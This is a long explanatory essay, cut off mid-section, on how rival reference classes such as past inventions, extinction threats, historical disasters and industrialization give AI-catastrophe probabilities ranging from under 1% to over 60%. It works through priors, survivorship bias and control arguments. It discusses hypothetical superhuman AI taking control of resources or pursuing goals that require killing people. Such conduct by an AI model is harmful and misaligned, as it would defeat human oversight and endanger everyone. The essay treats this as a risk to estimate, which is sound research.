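# How likely is AI catastrophe? The range of probabilities implied by rival reference classes

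## How a reference class becomes a probability of AI catastrophe

Some AI researchers and philosophers worry that an AI system more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task could kill everyone, or take lasting control of humanity's future. No such catastrophe has happened, so forecasters can't calculate the odds from earlier ones. They can instead collect past events that resemble the arrival of such a system and count how many ended in disaster. They call these events a reference class, and the share that ended in disaster the base rate.

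The estimated probability of AI catastrophe depends heavily on what one takes AI to resemble. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), considers many possible reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. If superhuman AGI is classed with other inventions that people had reason to fear, his lowest estimate of the chance that it causes human extinction within fifty years is 0.61%. If its arrival is compared to the arrival of humans among the large animals of the last ice age, the base rate of extinction soon afterwards is 50% when he counts species and 67% when he counts genera, which are groups of closely related species. These estimates for the same future event differ by a factor of about a hundred.

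### From a set of cases to a number

Car insurers routinely use the same procedure. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a new 22-year-old customer will have an accident (the figures here are invented). It first has to define what counts as an accident, since scraped doors are far more common than deaths, and it settles on any accident that leads to a claim. It then chooses its cases, say the 2,000 drivers under 25 it insured last year, and finds that 160 of them claimed. The base rate is 160 divided by 2,000, or 8% a year.

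If the customer wants a three-year policy, the insurer must convert her annual risk of 8% into a three-year risk. Her chance of getting through one year without a claim is 0.92. If the risk stays constant from year to year, her chance of getting through three is 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.78, so the three-year risk is about 22%. Finally, the insurer adjusts this figure for whatever sets her apart from the other drivers under 25. If she drives half as far as most of them, the insurer will lower it, by an amount that is partly a matter of judgement.

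A count of zero needs separate treatment. If only 30 customers own a new model of car and none has claimed, the observed accident rate is zero, but no insurer would conclude that the car cannot crash. A standard solution is to start with a probability distribution over possible accident rates, called a prior, and update it with the data. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives an estimate of (*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1) after *k* bad outcomes in *n* cases. For the new model that is 0.5 / 31, or 1.6%. For the 2,000 young drivers it is 160.5 / 2,001, which is still 8%. The prior hardly matters when the record is long and contains accidents. When the count is zero, as it is for human extinction, the estimate depends entirely on the prior and the number of cases.

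The same procedure applies to AI, but every step is less secure. For example, the unit being counted can differ between classes. In the class of inventions, each case is a technology, and humanity is always the potential victim. In the class of large animals, each case is a potential victim, a species or genus that already lived somewhere when humans arrived. Getting a probability of AI catastrophe from the animal class requires treating humanity as a random draw from the species that have faced a much more capable newcomer. The 0.61% and 67% figures are therefore shares of different kinds of things, though both are used to answer the same question.

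### One case, many classes

The insurer's 22-year-old customer may also be a nurse, live in the countryside and own a ten-year-old car. Each description puts her in a different class with a different accident rate, and nothing in the records identifies one of those rates as hers. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), where he argued that any individual thing has indefinitely many properties and therefore belongs to indefinitely many classes.

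Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who understood probabilities as frequencies, proposed choosing the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule often works well for an insurer with millions of records, but it has two weaknesses. Narrowing a class shrinks it, and a class that contains only the customer has no statistics. Two classes can also be equally narrow. The insurer might have good figures for young rural drivers (10%, say) and for young nurses (4%) but none for young rural nurses, and the rule then gives no way to choose between the two figures.

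Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the reference class problem arise both for people who define probability as frequency and for the main rival accounts, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief, at least if those accounts are to guide anyone's beliefs. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, found that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once, as an insurer does, but cannot solve it for a single individual. Anyone estimating the chance of AI catastrophe has only one case and no prospect of checking the method against many others.

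*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) illustrates the problem of choosing a reference class with a publisher forecasting a book's sales. The broadest class, such as all hardcover novels, gives the most reliable statistics, but its members may be too varied for a meaningful comparison. The same author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but the new book could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. This trade-off is more severe for AI. Inventions are a large class, but most have little in common with a superhuman mind. The emergence of a species far more intelligent than its neighbours is much closer to what people fear, but on the strictest reading it has happened only once, with *Homo sapiens*.

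### Why start from base rates at all

Kahneman's best-known argument for base rates is a story about a team he led in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on decision making. As he tells it in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft textbook would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed between seven and ten years. The expert had himself estimated two years a few minutes earlier, but the book took another eight.

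The team's first estimates came from what Kahneman and Tversky called the *inside view*, which works from the details of the case, such as how many chapters were written and how many were left, with a margin for delays. The expert's second answer took the *outside view*, which ignores those details and looks at how similar cases turned out. The inside view tends to be more optimistic because a project can fail in many ways, each too unlikely to plan for, and people underestimate the chance that at least one will occur. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) found the same habit in organisations, where decision makers treat each problem as unique and neglect statistics from the past. It argues that, when both are applied with equal skill, the outside view is much more likely to produce a realistic estimate.

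The two views can be combined. In a procedure proposed by Kahneman and Tversky, the forecaster chooses a class, finds its average, makes an intuitive estimate of the case at hand, judges how predictable such cases are, and then moves the estimate towards the average accordingly. In their example, a publisher has a hunch that a book will sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. He expects to pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this into a predictability score of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1), which gives a corrected forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If the score were zero, the publisher should forecast the average. People who doubt that anyone can foresee the effects of superhuman AI can use this reasoning to stay close to a base rate, but it does not help them decide which base rate to use.

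The evidence that the outside view improves forecasts comes from ordinary questions. *Inside/Outside View*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, describes a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. On average, they finished one day before it, which is also when they remembered finishing similar tasks in the past. In construction, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg built a database of major projects. According to Collins in *The outside view*, planners have used it to adjust cost estimates for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail. The American Planning Association recommended the method for non-routine projects in 2005, in a statement reproduced in *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

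Forecasting tournaments widened the range of questions to geopolitics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run the best-known of them, wrote with Dan Gardner in *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it. Experimental evidence also supports this, but less directly. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training module of less than an hour that taught several techniques, including comparison with similar cases. Over four years of tournaments, the trained forecasters were 6 to 11% more accurate than the control group. Because the module taught the techniques together, the gain cannot be credited to base rates alone, and Chang and colleagues left it to later work to determine which parts helped on which kinds of problem. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* notes that the questions in these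 tournaments also had short horizons, from a few weeks to several months.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe look decades ahead, and the event has no earlier instances or close relatives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised this objection to futurists who rely on the planning experiments. According to the LessWrong overview, he argued that one year's Christmas shopping is much more like the last year's than the invention of the internet is like the invention of agriculture. Kahneman and Tversky themselves acknowledged in 1977 that long-term forecasts always lack directly relevant data on outcomes, and they listed the date of a cure for leukaemia among the problems for which an expert has little to go on but the details of the case. They also pointed out that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. They claimed that base rates offer some protection against completely unrealistic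 predictions, and this modest claim carries over to AI more easily than the accuracy gains from tournaments do.

They also suggested getting around missing data by changing the quantity being compared. Development costs in two industries may be impossible to compare, but overruns as a percentage of budget can be compared quite well. Anyone who uses the history of other species to estimate the risk from AI is doing something similar. Humans have never gone extinct, but there is a historical record of the share of species lost after a more capable one appears.

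### Which catastrophe, and over how long

People arguing about AI risk often conflate outcomes with very different base rates. Extinction is the death of all humans. Disempowerment leaves people alive but permanently without control over their future. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other unrecoverable loss of humanity's prospects. A reference class with no extinctions may still contain many cases in which one group permanently lost its independence, so a low probability of extinction does not by itself imply a low probability of existential catastrophe.

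The period matters nearly as much. A per-event risk is the chance that one occurrence causes the outcome, while a per-period risk is the chance that the outcome happens within a stated number of years. The two differ whenever the event is rare or frequent. For example, Freitas-Groff puts the chance that a single wartime biological attack kills eight billion people at about 0.0087%. He counts six such attacks in the past two hundred years, so the risk per year is about 0.00026%. At that rate, one or two attacks would be expected over fifty years, which makes the fifty-year risk roughly 0.013%, higher than the risk from a single attack.

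### The first collection of classes

As far as Freitas-Groff knew, he was the first to try to assemble reference classes for superhuman AGI. He collected six groups: species or genera that emerged with much greater abilities than their neighbours, known threats of human extinction such as asteroids and engineered pandemics, governments and corporations, past inventions, AI systems to date, and defective consumer products.

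He looked in them for the probability of human extinction and for what he calls takeover, which is the share of the resources otherwise available to humans that superhuman AI would come to control. Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe because it leaves out permanent disempowerment, while takeover is in one respect broader because an AI that controlled a great deal might use it to people's benefit. He expects the true existential risk to lie somewhere between the two sets of figures. In most of his classes, a takeover figure of 20% means a fifth of the resources rather than a 20% chance of takeover. Only the figure for inventions is a probability, the chance that a major invention transforms the world.

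Each measure comes in up to three versions: the risk in the first ten years after superhuman AI arrives, in the first fifty, and over its whole existence. The risk should rise in that order, but it doesn't always, because it is hard to define what counts as one event. For AI systems to date, his average for fifty years is several hundred times his average for a single AI invention. He attributes this kind of reversal to a fluke in fitting a curve to very few incidents. His summary also gives the overall range, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, as the chance of extinction by 2070, whereas his method counts the fifty years from when the AI is invented. The two periods match only if that happens almost immediately.

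Freitas-Groff calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise, admits to playing "a bit fast and loose" with the exact model, and asks readers not to treat the figures as final. He uses his own judgement to decide which cases belong in a class, how to define the measure and how much weight each class deserves. He thinks past inventions are perhaps the class that superhuman AI most obviously fits, but he gives the most weight to newly capable species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to inventions and everything else.

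## Past technologies and known extinction threats: estimating from a record of zero

No invention has ever caused human extinction. If we used that past frequency as our estimate, the chance that superhuman AI will cause it would be zero, whether we counted seven inventions or seven hundred. A less confident estimate requires a prior, as with the insurer's new car model, and different priors give quite different risks from the same record.

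### Turning a zero into a rate

The usual priors for an unknown frequency have the same effect as adding imaginary cases to the real ones. The forecaster picks a number α and adds α bad outcomes and α harmless ones to the record. After *n* harmless cases and no bad ones, the estimate is α / (*n* + 2α). *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) lists three common choices. Pierre-Simon Laplace used α = 1, which gives 1 / (*n* + 2). The Jeffreys prior uses α = 0.5, which gives 0.5 / (*n* + 1). The third, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, is the limit as α approaches zero, and it gives an estimate of zero. After nine harmless inventions, the three estimates are 9.1%, 5% and 0%.

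Statisticians use all three priors to express ignorance, but about different quantities. Laplace's prior spreads belief evenly over every frequency from 0 to 1. Haldane's spreads it evenly over the logarithm of the odds, which puts nearly all of it close to 0 and 1. The Jeffreys prior lies in between. *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) explains the formula for it, which uses the amount of information a single observation carries about the frequency. Nothing in the history of technology favours one of these priors over the others.

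The choice of prior matters little when the record is long. Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise, as Hutter (2007) recounts in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. He believed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so the chance that it would fail to rise the next day was 1 in 1,826,215. The Jeffreys prior would halve that, but both chances are tiny. For a record of nine inventions, the same change lowers the estimate from 9% to 5%.

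The Jeffreys prior also gives awkwardly high probabilities at the start of the record. Someone using it would have given the first threatening invention in history a 50% chance of killing everyone, the second 25% and the third 17%. Freitas-Groff, who uses this prior, expects his extinction figures for inventions to be too high for this reason. He suggests treating them as roughly an upper bound, because they ignore all other evidence, including how long humans have already survived.

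Haldane proposed a different remedy in 1932, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) reconstruct in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. Laplace's prior gives zero probability to the possibility that the bad outcome never happens, however many cases there are. Haldane gave that possibility half of the initial probability and spread the other half as Laplace had. After *n* harmless cases, the chance that the next one is harmful is 1 / (*n* + 2)², which for nine inventions is 0.8%. The gap between the two rules widens when they are used to predict more inventions. After nine harmless inventions, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that the next ten will all be harmless, while Haldane's gives 95%.

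Haldane's rule looks more sensible for sunrises than for inventions. A forecaster who starts out 50% sure that no technology can cause extinction has assumed, before looking at the record, at least a 50% chance that AI can't. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan, whom Wagenmakers and colleagues quote, thought that rules like Laplace's give only the minimum confidence that a run of cases can justify, and that other knowledge may raise that confidence. With inventions, other knowledge can also lower it, because recent technologies are far more powerful than most of those in the record.

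### Counting the inventions

Freitas-Groff took his cases from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He estimates the chance of extinction within fifty years of a threatening invention in three ways, getting 0.61%, 5.0% and 6.33%. Each estimate equals 0.5 / (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of inventions counted, so the three counts are 81, 9 and about 7.

To get 5%, he picked out every invention in the timeline that he could imagine risking something like extinction, then grouped them into nine fairly distinct categories. None of the nine had caused extinction, so the estimate is 0.5 divided by 10, or 5%. With eight categories it would have been 5.6%, and with ten it would have been 4.5%.

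He got the 0.61% figure by counting each invention on the list separately. For the 6.33% figure, he used the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly claim could cause extinction to estimate how many past technologies he would have found threatening at the time. The table shows what each count gives under the different rules, along with a bound explained below.

| What counts as a case | Harmless cases | Jeffreys prior | Laplace's rule | Haldane's 1932 rule | Risk at which so clean a record has a 1% chance |
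|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 0.015% | 5.5% |
| Each category of invention | 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 0.83% | 40.1% |
| Past inventions, at today's share of threatening ones | 6.9 | 6.33% | 11% | 1.3% | 48.7% |

The difference between 0.61% and 5% comes mostly from whether the unit is an invention or a category. If 81 inventions fall into nine categories, the average category contains nine, and nine inventions that each carry a 0.61% risk carry about 5.4% together, close to the figure for a category. Hutter lists this sensitivity to regrouping among the standard criticisms of Laplace's rule. The estimate therefore depends on whether superhuman AI will be one invention or a family of them. If many developers keep building new systems, a family seems the better description, which favours the figure near 5%.

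Freitas-Groff also gives ten-year risks of 0.54%, 4.5% and 5.9%, slightly lower than the fifty-year risks. The formula takes no account of how long an invention has to do harm, so the difference comes from the number of cases counted. The ten-year figures imply slightly more cases (91, 10 and about 7.5), presumably because an invention that is thirty years old has a complete ten-year record but not a complete fifty-year one. The calculation therefore gives almost no information about when an extinction would happen.

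### What a short clean record can rule out

Many values besides a single estimate such as 5% would fit the same record, as Freitas-Groff shows with a second calculation. If every threatening invention carries the same risk *p*, the chance of getting through *n* of them unharmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 1% and solving for *p* gives a bound of 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*), which is 40.1% for nine categories. If each category had carried a 40% chance of ending humanity, there would still have been a 1% chance of the clean record we have. The bounds for the other two counts are 5.5% and 48.7%.

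The 40.1% is only the level of risk at which the clean record would become very surprising. It is not a forecast, and it does not mean there is a 1% chance that the risk is higher. He labels it a 99th percentile in his tables, but the formula contains no prior, and without one it cannot give the probability of any level of risk.

Lower risks are much harder to tell apart. Nine harmless categories are about 90 times more probable if each carries a 1% risk than if each carries a 40% risk, so the record counts heavily against 40%. They are only about 1.4 times more probable at 1% than at 5%, so two people who disagreed about whether the risk was 1% or 5% should disagree almost as much after looking at the history of technology. A record of 81 separate inventions would distinguish better between 1% and 5%, but only if all 81 were comparable threats.

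We can only judge in hindsight which past inventions count as possible extinction threats. A reader who knows that an invention turned out to be harmless may find it hard to imagine fearing it, and leaving it off the list shortens the record and raises the estimate. A more imaginative reader can think of a doomsday story for almost anything, which lowers the estimate by padding the record with inventions that never threatened anyone.

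One way to limit hindsight is to count only the fears that people voiced at the time. For example, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) describes fears that collisions in the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, might create a black hole, convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter or set off a change in the vacuum that would destroy everything in its path. These fears led to a technical report, which pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature at least a thousand times as often. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with their own estimate that such natural catastrophes strike a planet at most about once in a billion years, and concluded that the risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion a year.

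The reassurance about the collider came from physics, not from how earlier scares had turned out. If the collider is listed among threatening inventions, it counts as a full harmless case and lowers the estimate for AI, even though the physics suggests it was never dangerous. There is no comparable natural experiment that could show superhuman AI to be safe.

### Threats with a physical or statistical basis

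Another approach is to use extinction threats that researchers have quantified. Freitas-Groff's class includes asteroids, exploding stars, gamma-ray bursts and biological attacks, but excludes any estimate that rests only on someone's confidence. He uses this class because superhuman AI may simply be another of the things that people argue could cause extinction, and because extinction may be so difficult to bring about that its probability has a similar order of magnitude whatever the cause. Extinction is difficult, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), because a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

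The average risk in this class is 0.0054% over fifty years, or about 1 in 19,000. The highest is 0.056%, about a tenth of the lowest figure for inventions. The average is for a single threat, so the combined risk from all of them would be higher.

The highest figure comes from bioterrorism. No attack has come close to causing extinction, so the estimate requires extrapolation. Freitas-Groff adapted it from work by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that deaths follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. Extending that pattern to all 8 billion people gives a 0.00112% chance that a single attack kills everyone. With about one attack a year, the risk over fifty years is 0.056%.

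Some of the astronomical figures look too high. Freitas-Groff's yearly risks imply a dangerous supernova every 5 million years and a dangerous gamma-ray burst every 2.5 million. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the interval for such events at 250 to 500 million years. The hundredfold difference suggests that Freitas-Groff entered risks per century as risks per year. Correcting this would leave the maximum unchanged and lower the already tiny average.

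The more serious weakness is that past events cannot reflect technology that did not yet exist. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of up to a 1 in 30 chance that engineered biological agents will cause extinction in the coming century. The bioterrorism figure above is equivalent to about 1 in 900 over the same period. Ord's estimate is a personal judgement, and other researchers consider the risk extremely low, but past attacks cannot show who is right about weapons that nobody has built.

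Freitas-Groff thinks this class probably understates the risk from AI, mainly because accidents do not pursue goals. An AI system whose goal was to kill people, or required their deaths, could keep searching for survivors until none were left. The largest of his figures comes from deliberate attacks, which offers some support for this. However, even hostile people rarely want to kill everyone. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to weaponise anthrax, hoped to wipe out humanity but planned to spare its own members. Freitas-Groff also mentions that the class might overstate the risk from AI, because the ability of its threats to kill everyone has been checked against evidence, and one might give a lower probability to a more speculative danger that lacks such evidence.

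### Disasters that killed part of humanity

Disasters that killed a large share of the population offer a less speculative starting point. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, collected them from Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% in under a decade (eight famines, five wars and four epidemics). Eleven of these have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

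Among disasters of this size, frequency falls roughly in proportion to severity, so one that kills ten times as many people is about a tenth as common. Steinhardt uses this pattern to put the rate of disasters that kill 10% of humanity at 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years. He does not extend it to disasters that kill everyone, but doing so would give a rate of 0.02% a year, or about 1% over 50 years.

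That last step assumes that the pattern holds well beyond the disasters it was drawn from, and that the last survivors are as easy to kill as the first victims. The second assumption seems unlikely for most of the causes on the list, since an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect and a famine eases when there are fewer people to feed. The pattern also overpredicts smaller disasters. It implies that a disaster killing 0.1% of humanity should occur about once every five years, but in Steinhardt's data one occurs about every twelve. Missing records might explain the gap, or the data might follow a different curve. One alternative curve that Steinhardt considers would also make the very worst disasters rarer.

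Other evidence suggests that historical averages can be too low. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found that the true average death toll of wars is probably much higher than the recorded average, because the largest wars account for much of the expected harm and a limited record can easily miss them. The rate may also have changed over time. On Steinhardt's longer list, the number of famines fell from nine in the first half of the twentieth century to one in the second, and the number of major wars fell from five to one.

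Technological accidents killed far fewer people than any of the five kinds of event Steinhardt collected. He concludes that being a new technology is not enough to raise a risk far above the historical rate, so he looks for features that a technology shares with things that have killed many people. He thinks AI has several, since it can copy itself as a pathogen does and AI systems could learn to coordinate as groups of people do. He therefore expected AI to add about ten percentage points to the 5% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years.

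### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Humanity's long survival puts a limit on some of these risks. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so they consider higher rates practically impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so they consider higher rates unlikely. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the one-in-ten threshold drops to 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than 0.006% over fifty years.

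This is essentially the calculation behind the 1% bound for inventions, but it counts years instead. Freitas-Groff's formula gives a yearly risk of 0.0023% for 200,000 years, compared with 40.1% per category for nine categories. The longer record can rule out high risks because it includes many more chances for humanity to have died out.

Humanity's survival for 200,000 years also casts doubt on extending Steinhardt's pattern to total extinction. If the risk of extinction had been 0.02% a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about four in a billion billion. Either the frequency of disasters drops much faster than the pattern implies as they approach total extinction, or modern conditions have made extinction far more likely than it used to be.

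An obvious objection is that survivors will always find a record with no extinctions. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that even if catastrophes typically sterilised a planet every 10,000 years, anyone able to ask about the risk would be living on a planet that had escaped. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, illustrates the effect with a simple model in which *P* is the probability of a catastrophe and *Q* is the probability that humans survive it. Among the histories that still contain humans, the share with a catastrophe in their past is *PQ* / (*PQ* + 1 − *P*). If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, that share is only 9%. If nobody can survive the catastrophe, *Q* is zero and survivors will never find one in their past, however common it is.

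Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that survivors in a very dangerous world would usually see a short record of survival. If humans typically went extinct within a thousand years, but normally took a million years to develop the ability to study their own past, the few who managed it would have done so unusually early. They would look back on about a thousand years of survival, not 200,000. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this ability as arriving by chance at a constant rate, their bounds change by less than a factor of two.

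The reply fails if the ability to ask the question always took nearly 200,000 years to develop. Every species that could ask it would then have a long record, and that record would be almost no evidence of how great the danger was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing could evidently vary.

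They also checked their bounds against evidence that does not depend on human survival. The typical extinction rates they cite for mammals are at most about 1 in 560,000 per species per year. People in South Africa thrived both before and after the Toba supervolcano erupted 74,000 years ago, and most great apes show no population collapse at the time, although some researchers have argued that the eruption nearly wiped out humanity. If humans had survived a long series of catastrophes by luck, their close relatives should show more damage.

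This defence is weaker for the record of inventions. In a very dangerous world, survivors would hardly ever have a record of 200,000 years without extinction, but a run of seven or nine harmless inventions would be much less unusual. Freitas-Groff thinks man-made threats are too recent for survivorship to distort their record heavily. Even if he is right, a record that short rules out only very high risks.

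Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. The researcher Seth Baum, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, adds that the bound does not account for how old threats might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. Nuclear weapons show how quickly the bound can stop applying. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between a third and a half. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the bound of 1 in 14,000. A count of past inventions would still include nuclear weapons among the harmless ones.

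## Industrialization: no extinction, large shifts of power

People who expect AI to take over most intellectual work often compare it to the Industrial Revolution, in which machines began to replace human and animal muscle. Most inventions change a single trade or a few habits, so few other events belong in this class. The adoption of farming is the obvious one, and a generous list might add the emergence of humans. None of these transitions caused human extinction, but they greatly changed who held power.

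### Why a perfect record of two gives a high estimate

For a record of *n* cases with no extinctions, the formula 0.5 / (*n* + 1) estimates the chance of extinction. It gives 16.7% if farming and industry are the only cases, and 12.5% if the emergence of humans is added. Both figures are far above the 0.61% that Freitas-Groff got from 81 separate inventions, though none of the three records includes an extinction.

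| What counts as a case | Harmless cases | Jeffreys prior | Laplace's rule | Haldane's 1932 rule | Risk at which so clean a record has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry | 2 | 16.7% | 25% | 6.3% | 90% |
| The same, plus the emergence of humans | 3 | 12.5% | 20% | 4.0% | 78.5% |
| Each threatening invention, for comparison | 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 0.015% | 5.5% |

The small classes give high estimates because their few cases affect the result less than the prior, which starts at 50%. The choice between the three rules affects the estimates more than the choice between two cases and three.

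Two cases also rule out very little. If the risk was 1% each time, surviving both transitions was only about four times as likely as if the risk was 50%. Someone who initially thought those two levels equally likely should end up only about 80% confident in the lower one.

The third case, the emergence of humans, is even weaker evidence than the table indicates. Humans were the newcomers, so they could hardly have been the victims. Counting their emergence as a harmless case lowers the estimate by a quarter but gives no reason for reassurance.

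### The chance that an invention transforms society

Extinction may be the wrong outcome to look for in economic history. Freitas-Groff also estimated how often a major invention changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution or the invention of writing did. Some inventions have done so, and because the count isn't zero, the estimate depends less on the prior. If two of 13 candidates had transformed the world, for example, the Jeffreys prior would give 2.5 / 14, or about 18%.

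His two estimates of the chance within fifty years are 1.25% and 17.8%, with a weighted average of 13.7%. The higher estimate comes from inventions that he could imagine fundamentally altering the world, grouped into categories, while the lower one comes from a much broader count of historic inventions. Most of the gap therefore reflects which inventions he considered candidates. His ten-year estimates are higher, at 1.37% and 19.5%, presumably because the choice of period also changes which inventions he counted.

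Freitas-Groff uses the probability of transformation as a proxy for his takeover share because nobody can measure what share of the world's resources the printing press controlled. He admits that a probability is "quite a different way of thinking" about a share. The probability would equal the expected share if a transformation gave AI control of all resources and anything less gave it none. A 17.8% chance of transformation would then mean an expected share of 17.8%.

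The Industrial Revolution shifted power from some people to others, such as factory owners and the governments of industrial states, but the machines themselves did not own property or make decisions. If takeover means that the technology itself gains control, past transformations contain no examples of it, and the estimate again depends on a prior and a handful of cases.

The stand-in can also make the risk look too small. Freitas-Groff suspects his transformation figures are a little low for superhuman AI, because there are other reasons to expect it to transform the world. For anyone who already accepts that it would, it is more useful to ask who lost power when earlier economies changed.

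### Whose outcome to count

Humanity as a whole benefited from industrialization. According to the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), two centuries of new technology have not caused ever-rising unemployment. If the outcome being counted is a permanent loss of economic usefulness for humanity as a whole, the observed base rate is zero.

Industrialization looks very different for people who worked for themselves. Freitas-Groff puts the self-employed share of Americans at "virtually 100%" before the Industrial Revolution and at 10.1% in figures the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 2016. If the loss in question is economic independence, the base rate is about 90%. The starting figure can't be literally right, since early America had many enslaved people, servants and hired hands, but a lower one would still imply that most self-employed people lost their independence.

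The figure for societies that did not industrialize is similar. Freitas-Groff considered using the disappearance of languages to track the fate of indigenous peoples, and cited a 2004 article in *Science* for a projection that 90% of minority languages will go extinct. Conquest by industrial powers was one cause, but many languages were declining for other reasons. Still, the rate at which less industrialized peoples lost their own languages and institutions is much closer to 90% than to zero.

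Freitas-Groff left both measures out because they mostly capture absorption or assimilation, which he did not think resembled extinction. That is a good reason to exclude them from an estimate of extinction, but a weaker reason to exclude them from an estimate of disempowerment, because a people can survive absorption and still lose control over its future. The language figure is the more relevant of the two, because an employee has given up some independence but may earn more than a self-employed weaver did, and can still vote and change jobs.

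These high base rates also rest on less evidence than they seem to. Counting workers instead of transitions increases the number of cases from two to millions, so many that the prior no longer matters. But the workers all went through the same transition, so their outcomes aren't independent. The 90% figure describes how industrialization turned out for one group, not how often economic transitions turn out that way.

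The effect of industrialization on workers would also have looked much worse after fifty years than after two hundred. Drawing on the economic historian Robert Allen, the IMF article reports that output per worker rose early in the Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated. Wages kept pace with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century.

Working horses lost more than any human group in this comparison. Weavers who lost their trade could in principle do other work, and their descendants eventually shared in the growth. Horses were kept mainly for their muscle, and farms and cities had little use for them once engines could supply it more cheaply. People who think AI will leave humans in the weavers' position and people who fear it will leave them in the horses' position can agree on the history but disagree about whether there will be any useful work that machines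 can't do better than people.

### The case for slow, manageable change

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and other powerful general-purpose technologies. They think a technology affects society when people deploy it, not when someone invents it, and that deployment is slow. Developers have to turn a new method into a product, users have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws then have to adapt. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

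Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to be gradual, though not small, even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. Gradual effects would give institutions time to respond. The journalist Derek Thompson summarises the pattern they have in mind as short-run pain and long-run growth, using the internal combustion engine and farm employment as his example.

They also expect people to remain necessary. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan uses the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for redefining nearly all work. As machines took over physical tasks, more people came to operate and supervise them. He thinks people will increasingly specify what AI systems should do and keep them under control.

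The history of slow deployment is good evidence about how fast AI will be deployed, but much weaker evidence about whether it will be safe. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. The guide largely separates the two issues. Its argument for safety is that people can control AI systems without first ensuring that the systems have the right goals, and that such control doesn't seem especially hard to achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject this one. For a reader who does, the history of electricity or steam doesn't support a low probability of catastrophe.

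They also limit how far into the future the comparison applies. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict computers. They say they do not know what will follow the period they describe. *What will be left for us to work on?*, from AI as Normal Technology, says the framework applies unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves, and argues that even then no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

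### The case for losing influence

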